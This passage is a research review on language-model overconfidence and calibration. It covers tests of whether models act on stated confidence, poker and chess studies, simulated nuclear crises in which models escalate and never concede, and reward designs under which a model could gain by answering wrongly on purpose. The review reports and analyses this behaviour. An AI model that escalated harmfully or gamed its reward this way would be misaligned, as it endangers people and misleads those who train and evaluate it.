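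A sale with a stated limit still leaves out the model's estimate of its chance of winning, which is central to the settlement condition. An experiment could include this estimate by having two models prepare for a debate over a prize, privately estimate their chances of winning, and then have the option of dividing the prize instead of paying to debate. If overoptimism prevents settlements, pairs whose estimates add up to more than 100% plus their combined costs, as a share of the prize, should fail to settle more often than other pairs. If these pairs settle just as often, and for less than their own estimates would justify, agreeableness has outweighed their optimism.

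## Whether models act on the chances they state

An inflated estimate does harm only if a choice depends on it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of winning a contest but puts it at 75%, and the contest is worth entering only if the chance is above 60%. If the model acts on its stated figure, it enters a contest it should avoid. If the threshold were 40% or 90%, the error would make no difference, because an accurate estimate would lead to the same choice. If the model chooses on some other basis, its stated figure can't be used to predict what it will do. Similarly, in bargaining, the settlement condition predicts failure only for optimists who reject offers below their estimates.

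It is hard to show that a model's choice depends on its estimate. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues could not show this, because the models gave the chance and the decision together. When models state their confidence separately, their actions often contradict it. *Confident at the moment of action* cites research that found this, for example, when models bet on a prediction market or decided whether to use a tool. To find out whether confidence causes a choice, researchers have to change the confidence and see whether the choice changes.

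### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 2026 study from Google DeepMind, tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer a question. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain. The researchers took the probability the output layer gave the chosen option and rescaled it to match accuracy on a different set of questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked how likely it was to be correct.

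They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer. In the prompt, they urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o skipped 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or skip a question when its earlier confidence, measured from token probabilities, was about 77%. According to the fitted curve, it would answer about a quarter of the questions at 57% confidence and about three quarters at 97%. Confidence still affected its choices about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information.

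To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activations. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to skipping, then subtracted the average over 25 where it only slightly did. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this difference to the activations should raise Gemma's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

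Pushing Gemma towards high confidence made it answer more questions and get a larger share of them wrong. It normally skipped 28.2% of questions, but it skipped 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 53.7% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

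The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from the fifth option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma always gave the most probable option, and skipped a question when that was the fifth. Shifting probability away from the fifth option is therefore almost the same thing as skipping less often. The added activations also came from comparing strong and weak preferences for answering, so they may partly represent a willingness to answer rather than a belief about being right.

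In all four models, the written confidence ratings helped predict which questions a model would skip, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The ratings did this despite being worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They seem to reflect something that affects the models' choices. But the experiment did not alter stated confidence, so it does not show that changing what a model writes would change what it does.

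In a final test, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. A model that followed this instruction exactly would switch from answering to skipping when the threshold reached its confidence. GPT-4o's switching point was instead approximately:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

When the threshold was 46%, the model was as likely to skip as to answer even at 80% confidence. Skipping may have been sensible, since the prompt described it as asking an all-knowing model for advice and mentioned no downside.

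Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, skipping fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma skip most often at the 100% threshold. So the wording of the prompt can affect how closely a model's choices follow its confidence.

### Where the link breaks in games

To decide whether to answer a question, a model only has to compare one probability with a threshold. In a game, it has to predict what its opponent is likely to do and then choose the best response. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested these two steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a simplified form of poker, a party game about a secret word, and repeated games in which each player chooses between two actions.

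The researchers asked the models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or how often it chose A. They also trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the same facts from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of the five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

The models formed beliefs from their observations less reliably as the task got more complicated. When an opponent used one of two known strategies, probes on the larger models identified the right one more than 75% of the time. When each strategy also depended on the type of round, accuracy fell below 65%. The models' beliefs also responded less well to evidence as play went on. By the tenth round of the two-action games, the correlation between the changes in these internal beliefs and the changes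 that probability theory requires had fallen below half its initial value, and the later changes were too small.

Models lost much more in going from belief to action. In the two-action games, Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Acting on the belief that the probe read from its activations would have closed about 97%. Models also failed to make full use of the beliefs they stated.

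Sobotka and colleagues report that acting on the probe's estimate would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. This share exaggerates the problem because it counts even tiny gains. For example, a model that chose the best action 99% of the time could still gain slightly by always choosing it. Llama's 34.4% is a better measure of how much the models lost.

Some of that loss may have been unrelated to the models' beliefs. In one published example, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns it 4.2 or 4.4, depending on what the opponent does. B is better either way, so the model can choose it without any belief about the opponent. When payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all two-action games have such an action. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled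 B.

Changing the models' beliefs had a limited effect on their play. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different opponent's strategy, play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials of the two-action games, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the rate was close to chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions more but did not consistently improve their payoffs.

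These results are compatible with the DeepMind study, which tested whether confidence affects choices, not whether the choices are good. They may apply less to models that reason in writing, because the prompt for the two-action games asked for only the letter of the chosen action. They may also apply less to newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly closed in two-action games but reappeared in games with three actions.

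### Confident captures in hidden-piece chess

*Confident at the moment of action* tested models against a simple chess program in a chess variant where a player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On each turn, the model chose a move and, in the same reply, gave probabilities for which of the opponent's pieces was royal.

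Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes captured a piece after giving it at least a 50% chance of being royal. It was right in none of 22 such cases in the first set of games and 1 of 40 in the second, or 1 of 62 overall. Other models did better, though they made few such captures. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 when it could write longer replies. Only the difference between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically clear.

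Flash-Lite's captures mostly did not follow from its stated beliefs. Before 91 captures, it had named at least two pieces that might be royal, and in 67 of those cases it captured a piece it had not named. In one game, it gave two pieces 70% and 20% chances of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal. Someone who looked only at the result would have concluded that the model knew where the royal piece was.

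### Why players act on their errors

Players who act when their estimates are highest will often act on their worst overestimates. Suppose each of 100 pieces has a 20% chance of being royal. A model gives 20 of them, chosen at random, a 60% chance and the other 80 a 10% chance, so its estimates correctly average 20%. But if it captures only the pieces it rates above 50%, about 4 of those 20 will be royal, while its estimates imply 12.

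Selecting only high estimates would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, because 60% of the pieces it rated at 60% would be royal. The selection only exposes errors that cancel out when all the estimates are averaged. The same applies to the 62 captures, which are a sample of Flash-Lite's highest estimates whether or not those estimates led it to make the captures.

Another kind of selection comes from the opponent. The chess program moved royal status when its royal piece came under attack, and it preferred pieces that were well defended and not under attack. The pieces a model could capture were therefore less likely to be royal than the others. A model that overlooked this would be most overconfident about the pieces it could capture.

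Selection cannot explain the whole result, since Flash-Lite's estimates were also poor on turns without a capture. Once royal status could have moved, they were less accurate than giving every remaining piece an equal chance. The task was very hard, and even a purpose-built program did not reliably beat equal chances. But a model that cannot identify the royal piece should assign each remaining piece the same probability.

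### Newer models in the same game

*Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (Joshi, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, tested whether the chess study's result would hold up. When the original test was repeated on new games, Flash-Lite's estimates were again worse than assuming equal chances, with an excess error of 0.053 on the Brier scale. In a rebuilt version of the test on the same day, the excess was only 0.010, which could be due to chance. A longer run of the rebuilt version gave 0.024, which was statistically significant.

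In the rebuilt version, the model was asked for its move and its probabilities separately and had a medium level of reasoning. There were other changes too, so it is unclear which one mattered. The probabilities Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash gave in this version were slightly more accurate than equal chances, and so were GPT-5.6's in a closely similar test.

The newer models usually acted on their confidence when it was correct. When they could capture the royal piece and had given it at least a 50% chance, the two newer Gemini models took it in 181 of 203 cases and GPT-5.6 in 23 of 29. In the original games, Flash-Lite took it in 1 of 6. The newer models did not see their stated probabilities when choosing moves, so they cannot simply have matched their moves to those numbers.

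The position on the board may still have caused both the belief and the capture independently. Joshi's figures also leave out confident beliefs that were wrong, so they do not show how often acting on confidence succeeded.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

A war game gives a model more reason to forecast its rival's behaviour, because both sides choose at the same time. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose its own action, which could differ from the announcement. The models forecast their rivals' moves, not their own chances of victory, so the simulation tests only whether misjudging a rival leads to escalation.

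Payne scored actions on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores. In the table, a positive forecast error means rivals were more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average forecast error | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
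| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

These results show no sign that escalation came from underestimating rivals, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals most but reached tactical nuclear use least often. In games without a deadline, it expected restraint, showed restraint and lost. Claude used nuclear weapons most often, although its forecasts had almost no average bias. Gemini expected more aggression than it met, and it was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

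Claude's explanations sometimes suggest desperation. In one case, it wrote that it was going well beyond the action it expected from its rival because its military position was catastrophic. In another, it threatened a strategic nuclear strike despite acknowledging on the same turn that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation.

Deadlines could have a similar effect. GPT-5.2's typical peak of escalation rose from 175 in games without a deadline to 900 in games with one. If a model is sure to lose when time runs out, and treats every defeat as equally bad, even a 10% chance of winning through escalation is better than waiting. The model can therefore choose to escalate even when it judges its chances accurately. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

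Claude lost one game because it misjudged a rival. It was close to victory with one turn left after the current one, and it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude expected no more than a nuclear demonstration and was unprepared when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won.

The simulation's design also encouraged escalation. The prompts gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability, and some told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. Accidents cannot explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that the models may have learned in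 training to escalate but not to give in, or that they believed any concession would ruin their reputation.

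## Whether training inflates a model's view of itself or lowers its view of rivals

Researchers can find out which stage of training produced a model's errors by comparing versions of the model from before and after a stage, but not by looking at the finished model's errors alone. Most of these comparisons measure a model's confidence in its own answers, so they are much better evidence of how training affects a model's view of itself than of how it affects its view of rivals.

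### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has an incentive to be calibrated because of how it learns to predict text. For each token, it receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that "Paris" follows a certain phrase 60% of the time and the model gives it a probability of q. The average penalty is then:

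−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 0.6, so an exaggerated probability costs the model more than the true one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a similar result for whole texts. If a base model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts it considers likely, rescaling those probabilities would lower its penalty, so training should remove the error. Getting this total right is a weaker property than calibration at every level of probability, and it doesn't prevent mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to invent dates for at least 20% of birthdays.

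Post-training replaces this penalty with other goals. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots as evidence that the base model was well calibrated, and argue that later training can make a model less calibrated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* made the same comparison in six newer models, using the probabilities the models assigned to answer letters on general-knowledge questions. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points.

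| Model | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 22 | 25 |

Post-training raised the average error in the models' judgments of their answers by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Post-training also raised the models' accuracy on the questions by about 4 points.

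The average error in written confidence, stated as a percentage, also rose from 39 points in the base models to 61 in the post-trained models in chat format. The three wrong options in every question inflated both figures, but they do not explain the increase.

This comparison combines several stages of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separated two of them in versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good replies were both better calibrated than a version that had also learned from preferences between pairs of replies.

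Imitation training uses the same kind of penalty as text prediction, so a model still does best by giving the true probabilities. Preference training instead aims for the highest average reward. If one answer earns 0.6 on average and another earns 0.4, the model does best by always giving the first. Its probability for that answer then approaches 100%, even if the answer is often wrong. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

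Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration, however. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared earlier and later versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, which answer questions about images. After fine-tuning, calibration got worse on some sets of questions but improved on more.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

A model that always gives the best-rewarded answer will have extreme token probabilities, but this does not explain why it would also write "confidence: 9 out of 10". Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for an explanation in the reward models that developers use in preference training.

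A reward model, which gives each reply a score R, learns from pairs of replies by minimising:

−log σ(R(preferred reply) − R(rejected reply))

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred reply's score rises above the other's. The pairs rarely include stated confidence scores, so the reward model gets almost no training in recognizing when a high confidence score is justified.

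Leng and colleagues took replies from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. Given two copies of the same reply, the reward models they tested consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the reply was good or bad. This preference could therefore teach an assistant to write high scores whatever the quality of its answers.

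Before preference training, public versions of Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores on common-sense questions. Afterwards, as expected, most of their scores were near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training raised models' calibration error, but their detailed results are mixed. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it rose in five of the six tests that asked for direct answers, though by less than 2 points each time.

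The table, which covers Llama 3 8B's direct answers to the common-sense questions, shows why a model can have higher confidence and a lower calibration error. Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus calibration error.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
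| The same, with confidence scores in training | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| Corrected reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% | 0.56 |
| Corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 4.6 | 81.6% | 0.58 |

Although the model was overconfident at every level, ordinary training raised its confidence by about 1 point and its accuracy by almost 5, so the gap narrowed. The third version is a better test of the reward model's influence, because some of its training prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model then received. The sum rose to nearly 100% and the AUROC fell almost to chance, as one would expect if the model had learned to write a high score after nearly every answer. The effect was less consistent in Mistral.

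Leng and colleagues reduced the error in two ways. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence in preferred replies and low confidence in rejected ones. The other left the reward model alone and changed how its scores were used:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward when the reply is better than average and lowers it when the reply is worse.

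Both methods lowered the error, but neither improved AUROC in the table. In theory, the second method also encourages extreme confidence. Its bonus for a given reply is linear in s, so a model would get the largest bonus by stating 100% whenever the expected reward was above average and 0% otherwise, rather than by stating 70% for answers that are right 70% of the time.

### A penalty for hedging

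Preference training can also affect how certain a model sounds when nobody asks it for a confidence score. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and hedges, such as "maybe", in replies from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models trained on human feedback did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, a version trained only to follow instructions resembled the base model, which suggests that the change came with preference training.

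They then gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, followed by answer openings such as "I think it's". It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The reward model therefore penalised hedging heavily, but it also scored explicit certainty well below plain statements.

The human preference data used to train the reward model showed a much weaker version of this pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty rather than toward certainty. But people may hedge more when their answers are poor, so annotators may have rejected some hedged texts because the answers were poor.

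Removing hedges can make a model seem more confident even if it never claims to be certain. In another of their experiments, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, nearly as often as on statements that explicitly expressed certainty. A model trained to drop "maybe" could therefore sound overconfident even if the probability it would give when asked stayed the same.

### Why checking answers leaves confidence free

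Training on checked answers avoids the preferences of annotators. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The result does not depend on the stated confidence q. A model that is right 60% of the time gets the same reward whether its stated confidence is 60% or 100%, so this reward does not correct upward drift in stated confidence.

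Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to the reward. Writing c for correctness (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), their rule is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier score, which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Substituting this gives:

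expected reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance. When p = 0.7, its expected reward is 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

The rule also rewards accuracy. A calibrated model whose answer has probability p of being right receives an average reward of p², so it should choose the answer most likely to be right. Under the Brier penalty alone, the model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose. A certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence has no penalty, while a calibrated answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage such deliberate mistakes.

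Not every honest scoring rule works this way. With a logarithmic penalty, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0 and so be the better choice.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions whose answers required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares the results on questions of this kind with the average on six other question sets.

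| Training | Accuracy, same task | Error, same task | AUROC, same task | Accuracy, other sets | Error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model must have been stating almost complete confidence in nearly every answer, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% and its AUROC is exactly at chance. Its calibration error fell on the task it was trained on only because more of its answers were right, so the fall doesn't contradict the claim that ordinary training harms calibration. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose.

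The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the error on the trained task with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, which many methods for lowering confidence do not. The benefit came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on the same task only from 37 to 34 points, while the model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even when it skipped that analysis.

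The method is less reliable on unfamiliar questions. An error of 21 points is still large, and the model often assigned incompatible answers confidence figures that added up to more than 100%. In a mathematics version of the experiment, training first on examples of careful uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. All these results come from one fairly small model. Hathidara's training, which rewarded an agent's confidence at each step of a task, suggests that a similar approach can work beyond single questions.

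### Tests that reward guessing

The benchmarks that developers use to compare models can have a similar effect to a right-or-wrong reward. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit. On one of the nine, a model with a 25% chance of being right would score an average of 0.25 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure.

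Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering is better than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but this would put the threshold at about 67%.)

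Published results fit the idea that models have learned to guess. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer.

But guessing and overconfidence are different errors. A student who guesses on an exam may know that she has only a 25% chance of being right. Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model would guess, and why its answer might sound certain, but it gives the model no reason to write "90%" if someone asks for its chance of success. Kalai and colleagues also support their account of post-training with an argument about incentives rather than an experiment that trains one model under two grading systems.

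### Evidence that training can help

Post-trained models assess themselves quite well in some respects. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence these models state is often better calibrated than the probabilities with which they give their answers, estimated by asking each question ten times. The table shows some of the calibration errors, in points.

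| Model | Method | General trivia | Science questions | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Repeated answers | 14.0 | 25.6 | 45.1 |
| | Stated confidence | 6.8 | 23.4 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4 | Repeated answers | 7.8 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| | Stated confidence | 2.4 | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude 1 | Repeated answers | 7.4 | 21.6 | 43.2 |
| | Stated confidence | 4.9 | 26.5 | 44.0 |

Stated confidence was better for both GPT models on all three sets, but Claude 1 did worse on two of them. Asking for several possible answers and a probability for each helped considerably. With four guesses, GPT-4's error on the science questions fell from 20.1 to 5.6 points.

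Tian and colleagues compared two measures of the same finished model, so their results do not show that training improved stated confidence. Both measures could have been better before preference training. The later comparison of base and post-trained models found that stated confidence got worse, at least in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models it tested.

Models trained to reason may be an exception to the general pattern. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that they were better calibrated than comparable models without such training, across several prompting methods. Some of the reasoning models rarely considered their confidence until the researchers made them. The advantage may therefore come partly from having time to reconsider an answer, rather than from training on checked answers. But Damani and colleagues cite a study in which deeper reasoning sometimes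 made models more overconfident.

Models also differ in how often they claim complete confidence. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini reported exactly 100% confidence on 45.7% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o. A correction fitted to known answers brought GPT-4o's calibration error below 5 points on every benchmark, so its confidence scores must have contained useful information even though they clustered near 100%.

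Calibration can also improve in newer generations. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had half the calibration error of Opus 4.5 with nearly the same accuracy. These comparisons cannot identify the cause, since many parts of training may have changed between versions, but they show that overconfidence need not grow as developers train more capable models.

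### Whether training changes estimates of rivals

In all of these experiments, models judged their own answers, so the results provide no evidence that training lowers a model's estimate of its rivals. The debates and guessing games described earlier involved opponents, but they tested models that had already been trained. If anything, the guesses in those games suggest that models overrate other AIs.

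It is also hard to predict how greater confidence in its own answers would affect a model's comparison of itself with a rival. If training teaches a model to give high numbers whenever someone asks about quality or success, the model may overrate the rival as much as itself. For example, if both estimates rise by 10 points and the actual scores stay the same, overplacement does not change. This would fit the programming experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, in which models gave high chances of success to each other's code as well as their own.

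Overplacement would rise if the inflation applied mainly to the model's own work. Ownership bias, models' extra confidence in answers that appear in their own replies, could cause this.

Competitive training might directly lower a model's estimates of its rivals, but the usual reward would not require it. In self-play, a model learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. If it gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its reward does not depend on the win probability it states, just as a reward for right answers does not depend on stated confidence. A debate judge who prefers confident speeches could teach a model to belittle its opponent's arguments in public, though the model might still give an accurate estimate in private.

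The calibration reward could in principle correct win probabilities too. Replacing correctness with the contest's result gives an expected reward of p² − (q − p)², where p is now the true chance of winning. This would encourage the model both to win and to forecast honestly. However, a model that trained only against its current copy could get the best possible forecast score by always writing 50%. It would need opponents of different strengths to learn when 30% or 80% was the better answer.

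### A test at each stage of training

To find out whether training changes a model's estimate of itself or of a rival, researchers could save a copy of the model after each training stage. They could then ask each copy, in separate conversations, how many of a set of tasks it expects to complete and how many it expects the rival to complete. The rival should stay the same so that its actual score does not change, and every copy should get the same information about it, such as a sample of its earlier work.

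The change in overplacement between two stages then splits into the two errors:

change in overplacement = change in overestimation of self − change in overestimation of rival

The table works through an invented example with scores out of 100.

| Stage | Expected own score | Actual own score | Expected rival score | Actual rival score | Overestimation of self | Overestimation of rival | Overplacement |
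|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 62 | 55 | 63 | 60 | +7 | +3 | +4 |
| After preference training | 72 | 57 | 64 | 60 | +15 | +4 | +11 |
| After debate training | 73 | 58 | 55 | 60 | +15 | −5 | +20 |

Preference training raises overplacement by 7 points, because the model's overestimation of itself grows by 8 points and its overestimation of the rival grows by 1. Debate training then raises overplacement by another 9 points, entirely because the model's estimate of the rival falls. The model's error about itself does not change.

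Researchers should also ask the model for its probability of winning, because that probability can rise without a change in either expected score. If training caused such a rise, the model would have become more certain of winning without raising its opinion of itself or lowering its opinion of the rival.

The test would need a large set of tasks. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 57%, the actual score would have a standard error of about 5 points, which could hide most of the changes in the example. With 2,500 tasks, it would fall to about 1 point. Using the same tasks at every stage would make the comparison more precise, provided none of them appeared in training.

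The hard-easy effect poses another problem, because a model that improves in training may become less overconfident only because the tasks have become easier for it. Reporting results separately by task difficulty would help. Researchers could also train a second copy for the same length of time without an opponent. If only the copy that trained in contests began to underrate the rival, competition would be the likely cause. Asking both copies about models they had never faced would show whether the lower estimates applied only to opponents or to other models in general.

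Part of this test requires no new training. The Llama 3 and Tulu 2 models that Leng and colleagues compared are public in versions from before and after preference training. The three versions of Mistral 7B in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* are also public. Researchers could ask each version to forecast its own score and a fixed rival's, then check both forecasts. Only the test of competitive training would require them to train a model or get intermediate copies from a developer.
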